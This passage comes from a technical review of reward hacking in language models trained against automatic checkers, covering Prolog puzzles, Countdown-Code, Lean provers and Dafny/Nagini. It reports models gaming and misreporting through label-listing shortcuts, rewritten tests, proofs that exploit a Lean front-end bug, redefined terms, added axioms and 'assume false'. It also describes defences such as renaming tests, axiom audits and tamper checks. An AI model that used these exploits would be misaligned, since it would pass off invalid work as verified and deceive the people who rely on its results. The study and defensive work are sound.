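Tan's filter removed weak specifications and easy tasks together, so we can't separate the two effects in the results. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, using logic puzzles instead of programs. They trained the same model twice on the same tasks and changed only the checker.

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a collection that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, generated automatically. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find the rule behind the labels and write it in Prolog, a logic programming language. A very small puzzle looks like this:

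```
eastbound(train0).   has_car(train0, car0).   car_color(car0, red).
westbound(train1).   has_car(train1, car1).   car_color(car1, blue).
```

The intended answer is `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`, which means that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The weak checker runs the answer and tests whether it classifies the given trains correctly. The answer `eastbound(train0).` also passes, although it only repeats a label from the question. The prompt requires a general rule, but the checker doesn't test for one, much as the weak sorting contract doesn't require a permutation.

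A third answer, `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).`, looks like a rule but still picks out a single train, because only `train0` has that car. GPT-5 once wrote a longer version that listed cars from many trains, joined by "or". Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pressured the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, and this version has that form.

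### Renaming the trains

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing catches both shortcuts by running the same answer on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names. Colours and other properties stay the same:

```
eastbound(t1).   has_car(t1, c1).   car_color(c1, red).
westbound(t2).   has_car(t2, c2).   car_color(c2, blue).
```

The two puzzles are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same logical structure, so a rule about structure works on both.

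| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train with a red car is eastbound | passes | passes |
| `train0` is eastbound | passes | fails |
| A train with the car `car0` is eastbound | passes | fails |

The second and third answers fail because neither implies that `t1` is eastbound. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

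Renaming only catches rules that depend on names. A model could still pass both checks without finding the common pattern by describing each eastbound train in full ("has a long red car and a short blue one, or has ..."). The prompt calls for the shortest rule, but neither checker measures length.

Programs allow a similar test. If every element of a vector goes up by 10, its largest element should too, so the program from the self-play example that returns 2147483647 for every vector fails. For sorting, adding 10 to every element of a list should add 10 to every element of the sorted list. A program that always returns the empty list passes this test because its output has no elements. This kind of test can therefore supplement a contract but can't replace the missing clause.

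### Two training runs

Both runs started from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and used the standard Olmo 3 reinforcement learning setup for about 500 steps. One run rewarded answers that passed the weak checker, and the other rewarded only answers that still passed after renaming. Helff and colleagues tracked both scores, each out of 10, throughout training.

With the weak checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that the weak score kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. If every answer scored either 0 or 10, roughly 35% of answers were shortcuts by then. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

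The runs differed only in the checker, so this is good evidence that the weak checker's omission caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues report only one run with each checker, on one model and one type of puzzle, so the step at which shortcuts appear could vary a lot.

This exact trick wouldn't work against a program verifier, because a contract covers every allowed input, while a puzzle has a fixed list of trains. But the weak checker applied its test correctly, since the shortcut does classify every given train correctly. A verifier with a weak postcondition can likewise accept a program that meets the postcondition but not its intent, and Tan's model exploited such postconditions in Dafny.

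### Which models took shortcuts

Helff and colleagues also gave existing models one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles. The table shows the number of shortcuts for some of these models.

| Model | Easier half (500 puzzles) | Medium (250) | Hard (250) | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
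| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Shortcuts were much more common on harder puzzles, which have more trains, more properties and longer rules. Across all the models, only about 40 of roughly 500 shortcuts came from the easier half of the puzzles. But GPT-5 Nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, so the overall trend mostly reflects that model's behavior.

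Difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini at high effort failed to find a real rule for about half of the hard puzzles. Mini submitted a shortcut in about 42% of those cases, and GPT-5 in under 1%.

GPT-5 Mini took 0, then 32, then 83 shortcuts as it was given more computation at answering time. The research group's larger, undated leaderboard, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, shows that shortcuts don't always increase with computation. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, took 4 shortcuts at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high, while the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 44% to 68%. Extra reasoning may help a model find the shortcut, but it also helps the model find the rule, so that it no longer needs the shortcut.

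The paper describes shortcuts as specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The OLMo results fit this, since OLMo-3.1 took shortcuts and OLMo-3, which had less of that training, didn't. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also found much more gaming in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. But Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and the leaderboard lists many reasoning models that took no shortcuts, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Developers generally train reasoning models this way, so the training alone can't be enough to produce shortcuts. It presumably also matters which shortcuts the checkers let through.

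### When a flaw in the checker matters

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did more harm, and the amount depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" earned the reward and 0.6% when "python" did. The model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, while the one rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and invented the output.

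A weak contract resembles the second kind of error, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Such repeatable errors can still be fairly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks. Five runs used the original tests for the reward, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 per task. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two groups of runs differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set didn't grow over 400 steps.

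The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong all differed, so training had no single trick to reinforce. One might still emerge with larger models or longer training runs.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce them. Listing labels works on every train puzzle, whereas a bug that happens to slip past three tests usually doesn't help on the next task. The same distinction applies to contracts. Returning something trivial, such as the empty list, can satisfy weak contracts on many tasks. A contract that doesn't specify the order of two customers called Smith is also weak, but a program still has to sort the records to meet it. The number of weak specifications is therefore a poor measure of the risk unless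 someone also checks how many of them a trivial program can satisfy, as the exploit model in AlphaVerus does.

### A puzzle with an editable test

The models in these experiments couldn't change the checker. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lets models change it in an arithmetic game. In one puzzle, the model has to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once (for example, 83 − 96/6 − 10). It receives one Python file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both.

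The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes and on a small formatting requirement. A separate check, never used in training, compares the answer with the original numbers and target. An answer that passes the test but fails this check counts as gaming. One model changed the target from 57 to 175 because it had found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175. Another rewrote the test to always return `True`.

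When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to game the test. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the test, though about 1.2% of these had passed by gaming it. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gamed the test in 80–90% of their attempts at the peak. Llama-3.1-8B almost never did, and the smaller models stayed below 20%.

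The claim that 1% contamination is enough therefore holds for two of the six models. A control experiment supports it well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the team removed the gamed solutions before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, gaming stayed near zero and about 78% of answers were actually correct, the best result of any version they tried.

Smaller models were also affected when contamination was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a gaming rate of about 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of its 2,000 examples were gamed, and the proportion mainly affected how quickly it got there. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game with 10% gamed demonstrations and also found that training with a reward based only on the test quickly produced the exploit.

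In program verification, editing the test corresponds to altering the contract, which checks like Tan's already block. The finding about fine-tuning data is more relevant, because pipelines for verified code, such as *Propose, Solve, Verify*, also tend to keep any solution that passes. Khalifa and colleagues could remove every gamed solution because they knew the original puzzle. Removing programs that exploit a weak contract would require some other record of what the programs were meant to do, such as hidden tests.

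### Does gaming spread to other tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of their trained models Python tasks from HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They used a language model to judge whether each solution that passed the visible tests had gamed them, and its verdicts agreed reasonably well with human annotators'. The gaming rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder tasks from LeetCode, the three models' final gaming rates were between 10% and 14%.

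In the arithmetic game the fine-tuned models mostly overwrote the test, but on HumanEval they wrote programs that fitted the visible cases. One task asked for the largest number below n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model's program returned 1 for every input. A contract that required only that the result divide n and be smaller than n would accept this program for every n above 1. Another program stored the expected outputs for two specific lists and returned 0 for all others, which a verifier would reject under almost any useful contract.

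HumanEval is fairly close to the training task, since the prompts again supplied two files and told the model that its reward depended on passing the test. Still, penalising gaming in the arithmetic game reduced the gaming rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, so much of that gaming seems to have come from the arithmetic game.

Results from other groups vary by model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on 13 others. When not asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used the new ones in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. When asked, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so the models differed in how readily they used exploits rather than in their ability to find them.

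Anthropic has reported a broader effect, in which models that learned to game programming tasks also behaved badly on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to game the tasks, but the wider effect was inconsistent. One of the worst, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, misbehaved in 65% of cases on one test and in 6% or fewer on three others. Gaming may not account for the whole increase, because the model had first trained on synthetic documents describing the exploits, and a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned.

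## Trained provers and flaws in the proof checker

Even with a complete specification, a model can be rewarded for incorrect work if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof. The best-documented cases come from mathematics, where developers train models called provers to write proofs in Lean. The theorem corresponds to the specification and the proof to the program, so rewarding an invalid proof is like rewarding a program that violates its specification.

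### How a Lean proof earns a reward

Lean's designers kept the part that users have to trust small. This part, the kernel, checks proofs in a low-level form that leaves nothing implicit. People and models normally write tactics instead, which are commands such as "simplify this expression" or "search the library for a fact that fits". A proof therefore passes through three layers:

1. The front end reads the file, runs the tactics and assembles a low-level proof.
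2. The kernel checks that proof. If every step is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the store of results that later proofs can use.
3. An evaluation script reads the messages that Lean printed and reports success or failure. In training, this report becomes the reward.

A faulty tactic normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it builds. But the kernel can't reject a proof that never reaches it, and the script can handle the result incorrectly. For example, if a proof contains `sorry`, the placeholder for an unfinished part, Lean accepts the file, prints a warning and records that the theorem depends on an extra axiom. A script that ignored the warning would count the unfinished proof as a success.

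*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, calls the kernel the trust boundary. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement matches the original problem or whether the script reports the verdict correctly.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained provers with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO with 32 proofs per theorem, giving each proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. The small model solved 13 that the large one had missed. Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model's proofs often used certain lemmas about the sizes of sets, which the large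 model's proofs did not, and they presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

Jiang (2025) started a thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's forum to discuss the prover's results. By the next day, readers had questioned two of the small model's proofs, printed in the paper's appendix, because they seemed to contain no real argument. One did not use most of the theorem's assumptions. A user re-ran the team's solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, in the same version of Lean and at first found nothing wrong. But a checking server built for another prover, Kimina, classed one of the appendix proofs as incomplete.

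The cause was a bug in Lean's front end. When one of the search tactics finds nothing, it fills the gap with a placeholder, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. If the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped processing the theorem before it printed the warning or passed anything to the kernel. The script found no error or warning, so it reported success. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0, but DeepSeek had used 4.9.0.

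Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs that passed this way, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. Forum members objected when one of them called this a "soundness bug", a term they reserve for errors in the kernel. The kernel remained sound, but the complete checker accepted invalid proofs, and its verdict determined the score.

### Did training reinforce the exploit?

If such a proof had appeared in training and the checker had the same bug, the proof would have earned the full reward, and training would have made similar proofs more likely. Ren and colleagues published neither a count of these proofs over time nor a comparison with a model trained using a patched checker, so there is no direct evidence that this happened.

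It is plausible that training spread the exploit, though perhaps through imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The small model's 13 extra solutions came from a fast mode that writes proofs without reasoning first. With 1,024 attempts per problem, this mode solved 23 PutnamBench problems, while the same model's reasoning mode solved 11. On the other main benchmarks, reasoning helped. The fast mode had learned mainly through expert iteration, by imitating earlier proofs that passed the check, while the reinforcement learning stage was meant for the reasoning mode.

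The miniF2F proof suggests how a prover could learn in training to exploit a flaw in the proof checker. A forum user traced the proof to the benchmark's validation set, which Ren and colleagues had included in training. Their procedure used proofs that passed the checker as training examples for the next model.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later measured how much the small model relied on the exploit. They ran the model on 659 PutnamBench problems, both by sampling independent proofs and with a tree search that used Lean's verdicts to choose which proof plans to pursue. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind each proof that compiled, and removed the proofs that depended on the placeholder's axiom.

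| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

At 128 attempts, over 40% of the apparent solutions were invalid with either method. Tree search found more valid and more invalid proofs, but the invalid share was about the same, so there is little sign that it favoured the exploit.

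The same audit found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover, although their developers had also trained them with feedback from a proof checker. This makes it hard to accept Ammanamanchi and colleagues' claim that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. This exploit required an unusual combination of steps, which the other provers may never have sampled.

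### An exploit that spread during training

A later prover provides much better evidence of reinforcement. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 560-billion-parameter model at the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of its proofs that passed jumped, and the team investigated and found that the model was cheating.

Their checker required Lean to accept the file and the target theorem to match the original, but it let the model edit everything else. Provers have a good reason to edit the rest of the file, since a long proof often needs helper lemmas and definitions. The team found nine kinds of invalid proof, which fall into four groups:

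- Some files avoided the real theorem, either by proving a trivial one with the same name or by making Lean stop reading before it reached the real one.
- Others added assumptions, such as a new axiom or a contradictory premise.
- A third group changed the meaning of terms in the theorem by redefining a concept, a constant or a basic operation.
- The rest bypassed Lean's normal processing, for example by switching off the checks that prevent circular reasoning.

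A change in a term's meaning is especially hard to detect from the theorem alone. Suppose a sorting contract requires the output to satisfy the predicate `IsSorted`. A model that redefined `IsSorted` to be true of every list could leave the contract's text untouched and return any list. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the proof is valid under the new definition.

Wang and colleagues wrote a parser that converts both the original problem and the submission into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and compares them strictly. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the resulting model with the one that had continued under the old reward, using 1,024 training problems:

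| Proofs that passed | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| And the target theorem matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| And the syntax trees pass | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, the model appeared to solve nearly every problem, but 71% of the proofs that passed the old checks were invalid. Comparing the target theorem had caught only four of these invalid proofs. The repaired reward lowered the apparent success rate but raised the number of valid proofs by about three quarters. Both models started from the same point and trained for a similar number of further steps, so the reward is the most likely explanation for the difference. However, the team reports only one run with each reward.

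The repair did not remove the behaviour entirely. Of the 702 proofs by the second model that passed the old checks, 203 failed the new one. The model may have retained behaviour from before step 80, or the parser may have rejected some legitimate proofs. The figures could also be too favourable, because the second model trained against the same check that counts valid proofs. If that check failed to detect a trick, the table would count the resulting proofs as valid.

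### Checking the theorem instead of the messages

Upgrading Lean removes known bugs, and a list of permitted axioms protects against some unknown ones. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so an evaluator can have Lean list the axioms a finished theorem uses and reject the theorem if it uses any others. This catches placeholders, invented assumptions, and proofs that use a tactic for running compiled code, which requires an axiom that the compiler can be trusted. Compiler bugs have made it possible to prove a contradiction with that tactic.

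Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that this query would have exposed DeepSeek's invalid proofs. Lean had never added the theorems to its environment, so it would have reported an error that they didn't exist, rather than listing a forbidden axiom. In Vamshi and Yang's experiments, which used a later version of Lean, the invalid theorems did exist and depended on the placeholder's axiom. A script should therefore check that the theorem exists and that all its axioms are on the list of permitted axioms, because a search for one forbidden axiom could fail to detect a missing theorem.

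Kernel-level auditing goes further by using a separate program to export the low-level proofs from the finished file and run them through the kernel again, without relying on the front end's messages. Rute points out that this alone wouldn't have caught DeepSeek's proofs, because the missing theorems would not have been exported. It also can't detect a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

*Comparator*, a tool from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, combines these checks. It takes a trusted file with the problem and a separate file with the solution. According to the documentation of the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a marking tool for student work, Comparator rebuilds the relevant parts of the submission in a sandbox, exports them and replays them through the kernel. It also checks that the solution's statement matches the trusted one and that the proof uses only permitted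 axioms. It can run the proof through a second, independent kernel, in case the first has a bug.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but list the DeepSeek bug among the problems it doesn't address. Comparator's design suggests that it would catch the bug. If the theorem never entered Lean's environment, the export contains nothing to match against the trusted statement, so comparator should reject the solution.

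In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (December 2025) still described the tool as a beta version at best but encouraged people to test it. *Lean Eval*, a newer benchmark, now counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution.

### Can engineers close this route?

A flaw in the checker is easier to fix than a weak specification. Software can check whether a proof is valid and whether it proves the original statement, because these are formal questions that don't depend on what the author wanted. One repair to the checker also protects every task, whereas weak specifications need correcting one at a time.

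Even a perfect proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 by finding a trivial proof of a formal version that was weaker than Erdős had intended, an error nobody had noticed before. Comparator would accept such a proof, since the mistake is in the trusted file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found 398 machine-certified faults across 13 versions of their five benchmarks, mostly statements that were impossible to prove or true for trivial reasons, which upgrading Lean doesn't fix.

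But teams are slow to adopt fixes, because benchmarks and training tools depend on particular versions of Lean. Vamshi and Yang were still using Lean 4.15.0 in 2026, and they confirmed that the exploit worked in that version. Strict checking also takes longer, which matters when a training run like DeepSeek's produces 8,192 proofs per iteration, so teams have a reason to use a fast script during training and save the careful audit for the final results.

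That order is risky because a flaw in the checker can work on almost every task, so an exploit can spread quickly once the model finds it. A later audit can correct the published score, but by then the model has already learned from the invalid proofs. In reply to Rute, one forum member urged laboratories to use the safest available checker in the training loop, even if it is slower.

Lean is also an unusually favourable case because its small, trusted kernel can recheck a finished proof regardless of what the front end did. Dafny has no equivalent, because its verdict depends on its whole chain of translations and on the solver. Developers who train models on Dafny, or on the Python verifier Nagini, can penalise tampering that they recognise in the submitted code, but they can't recheck the proof with such a kernel.

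## A reward that checks the specification and the proof for tampering

A model can get Dafny or Nagini to accept its code without proving that it meets the original contract, either by changing the contract or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma and colleagues designed a training reward that checks every submission for both kinds of tampering and scores either one below an untampered attempt that fails verification. The reward also gives credit for partly finished proofs. It can't stop a model from exploiting a contract that was weak from the start, like the one that Tan's model satisfied by returning 0.

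### Writing code against a live verifier

Ma and colleagues made their tasks from programs that had already passed verification. For code generation, they removed the implementation and the proof annotations, and the model had to write both to fit the contract. For annotation repair, they removed only the annotations.

The Dafny programs came from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written code that yielded 626 code generation tasks for training and 124 for testing. The Python tasks came from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, George Ma, as the training study. *SWE-Proof* took 500 real issues from open-source projects such as Django and used a language model to write a Nagini contract for the behaviour that each fix requires. It kept a contract only if a reference version of the fix verified against it and the code from before the fix did not. The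 median contract is 117 lines long, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. The training study used 391 of the issues for training and 109 for testing.

The model works on a task for up to 20 turns. In each turn it can run the verifier and read which obligations failed, run the program on an input, check its own work for tampering, or submit. It can submit several times, and the best submission counts.

Ma and colleagues first trained a model on annotation repair alone, then froze it and used it as a proof specialist during code generation. The environment scores each submission once as the code-generating model wrote it and once with the specialist's annotations, and keeps the higher score.

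### Credit for unfinished proofs

Since GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same score, Ma and colleagues measure how much of the proof each attempt completes. They count the five kinds of proof obligation separately. If a task has N obligations of one kind and the verifier reports e failures of that kind, the share proved is

r = max(0, N − e) / N.

The obligation ratio, Ω, is the weighted average of these shares over the kinds that occur in the task:

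Ω = Σ w·r / Σ w.

In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. If a task has two postconditions and two safety conditions, a program that fails only one postcondition has a ratio of (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67. In annotation repair, where the code is already correct, invariants have the highest weight.

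The environment calculates each N from the incomplete program before the model starts. If the count came from the submission, a model could raise its ratio by adding invariants that are just `true`, since each would add a proved obligation.

The paper's logs show a weakness in this partial credit. When Dafny can't prove a loop invariant, it reports the failure but still assumes the invariant in the rest of the proof. One task was to find the first two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model began with a method that works only on sorted arrays, moving one index inwards from each end while i < j. It also declared i < j as an invariant. That invariant contradicts the condition for leaving the loop, so Dafny could derive anything afterwards, and it accepted the line `assert false`. Dafny reported only invariant failures, which the fixed count for this task evidently didn't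 include, so the wrong program got a ratio of 1.0. Two turns later the model submitted a correct search without the invariants needed to prove it, which got 0.67.

A failed assertion can have the same effect. In an annotation repair task, the model asserted the missing fact, and its score rose from 0.67 to 1.0 although Dafny couldn't prove the assertion. The extra credit was arguably deserved, since the model had used the assertion to locate the gap and closed it in the next turn.

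Neither trick earns the 2-point bonus for a verified program. But in a group where no program verifies, GRPO would favour a program with convenient false invariants over a correct one with an incomplete proof. Ma and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Hidden probes

A contract doesn't include the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues turned the annotations in each task's reference proof into hidden probes. The environment inserts each one into the model's program as an assertion, and the verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it.

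A linear search steps an index i through an array until it finds x, and the reference proof needs the invariant that x is not among the first i elements. Suppose the model has written only that i stays within the array's bounds. If the environment added the reference invariant to the loop's invariants, the verifier would assume it at the start of each pass and only have to show that the pass preserves it, which the code does. The probe would then succeed even though the model had contributed nothing towards it. The environment instead adds the reference invariant as an assertion at the top of the loop, where it has to follow from the model's own invariants, so the probe fails.

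Ma and colleagues tested probes both as invariants and as separate assertions, on programs with deliberately empty invariants. Most probes succeeded when inserted as invariants, and about a third as many succeeded as separate assertions. They also dropped probes that the verifier could prove without any annotations, which removed about two thirds of the probes and left most DafnyBench tasks with none. They used no probes for code generation, because a reference proof fits only the reference program.

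### The two checks

The specification check extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. It accepts changes to line breaks or clause order but rejects a weaker postcondition, a stronger precondition, a missing clause, a narrower type or a deleted termination measure.

The proof check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept something without proof, such as assumptions, axioms, lemmas with no proof, and directives that exclude code from verification. It ignores any that the task's author had already used.

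In annotation repair, the audit also rejects changes to the executable code. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a model that was supposed only to add annotations to a loop but changed `b := a+1` to `b := a`.

The specification check is stronger than the proof check because it compares the specification with the correct one, so its designers don't need to anticipate particular tricks. The proof check catches only the constructs on its list of forbidden ones.

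The specification check may not catch a model that redefines a term used in the contract, such as `IsSorted`. As the paper describes it, the check covers signatures, contracts and type declarations, but not function bodies. According to the main text, the Dafny code generation tasks leave out the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas, but the list in an appendix also includes functions. If the appendix is right, the model would sometimes have to define a term in the contract it has to satisfy, and could define it as always true.

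### Four submissions and their scores

The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1·[specification altered] − 3·[proof assumed] + 2·[verified and both checks passed],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The formula printed in the paper ties the bonus only to the proof check. However, the text and the logged scores show that an altered specification forfeits the bonus too.

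Three of the submissions in the table come from one episode of annotation repair on a method that collects the even numbers in an array. The other comes from a code generation task.

| Submission | Ω | Penalties | Bonus | Score | Range for this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof, contract intact | 1.0 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 2 to 3 |
| Honest attempt, one postcondition unproved | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
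| Nearly empty program, contract gone | 0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | −1 to 0 |
| Proof by `assume false` | 1.0 | −1 − 3 | 0 | −3.0 | −2 or lower |

Dafny reported success for the nearly empty program because a program without a contract leaves nothing to prove. It also reported success for the submission that used `assume false`. That submission received both penalties because it had also dropped a method from the frozen text. It would have scored −2 with the contract intact.

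A submission that alters the specification never scores higher than an honest attempt, and it can tie only when the honest attempt proves nothing and both score 0. A submission that assumes what it should prove scores lower than no submission, which receives a penalty of 1.5.

The penalties are weaker than they look, because an episode is scored by its best submission. The model submitted the nearly empty program on its third turn and the full proof on its fourth, so the −0.6 did not lower the episode's reward. GRPO also gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so training reinforced the text of the nearly empty program along with the proof. The negative scores matter only when the model finds nothing better, but a tampered submission never earns the bonus.

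### How often the audit found tampering

Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. The rate fell in every run, and for the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it ended near zero. On SWE-Proof code generation, it ended at 0.4%.

Ma and colleagues describe the early rate as the share of submissions in which an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told to leave alone. The logged episodes suggest that many failures were more innocent. In one, the model rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop, and in another, it left its explanations in the middle of the program. Training may therefore have taught the model to follow the format as much as not to cheat.

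The `assume false` case was deliberate. The task included a method `q` that had to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y, whenever y exceeds x by more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model worked this out and wrote in a comment that it was using an assumption to acknowledge the limitation. After the audit rejected the program, the model noted that `assume false` was on the list of forbidden constructs and wrote that "Regular `assume` might be allowed", but it ran out of space before it could try that.

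The audit can't detect a model exploiting an impossible contract that the task itself supplies. The other method in that task had to prove that 1 = 2, which follows from the impossible contract of `q`. The task supplied `q` without a body, and Dafny assumes the contract of such a method without proof. A model could therefore probably have passed both checks and received the full reward by calling `q` without changing it.

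No run trained a model without the audit, so how much tampering it prevented is unknown. The low final rates also include only tampering that the audit can recognise. It recognises nearly all tampering with contracts, but the rates would miss any way to assume a proof that is not on its list.

### Graded reward against pass or fail

To test the graded reward, Ma and colleagues repeated the 35B run with the same environment, settings and number of training steps, but gave a reward of 1 for a program that verified soundly and 0 for anything else. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the reference solutions. The table shows the percentage of held-out DafnyBench tasks on which the final program verified and passed the audit.

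| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

In code generation, the graded reward led to 116 verified programs out of 124, compared with 88 for the pass-or-fail reward. In annotation repair, the difference was two tasks out of 129.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both kinds of task, yet grading made a large difference on only one of them. The paper reports one run with each reward, so part of the gap could be due to chance. It also reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the held-out tasks, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

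Training with the graded reward made the model more likely to recover from a failed submission. Among DafnyBench code-generation episodes that began with a failure, 38.2% ended in a verified program early in training and 53.7% did late in training. Tan's 30B model rarely repaired anything, and its reward gave an empty method body the same partial credit as a serious attempt. The obligation ratio gives little credit to a body that fails its postconditions, which may explain some of the difference.

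The specialist contributed less than the grading. Without the specialist, the 35B model verified 110 of the 124 Dafny programs instead of 116. In one pair of episodes, both versions of the model wrote a correct selection sort, but neither found the invariant that every element already placed is no larger than any element still to be placed. The specialist added that one line and the program verified, while the version without the specialist failed in all five of its attempts.

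Smaller models gained less. Those with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters improved by 8 to 13 percentage points in code generation, to between 27% and 53%.

On SWE-Proof code generation, the 35B model went from 56.3% to 100%, or to 87.5% without the specialist. These results may come from fewer than the 109 tasks the paper states, because neither 56.3% nor 87.5% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 109. Both would fit a set of 16 or 32.

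Ma and colleagues then tested the trained models on three collections of short programming problems that they had kept out of training:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in Dafny | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval in Nagini | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| HumanEval in Verus | 17.2% | 36.6% |

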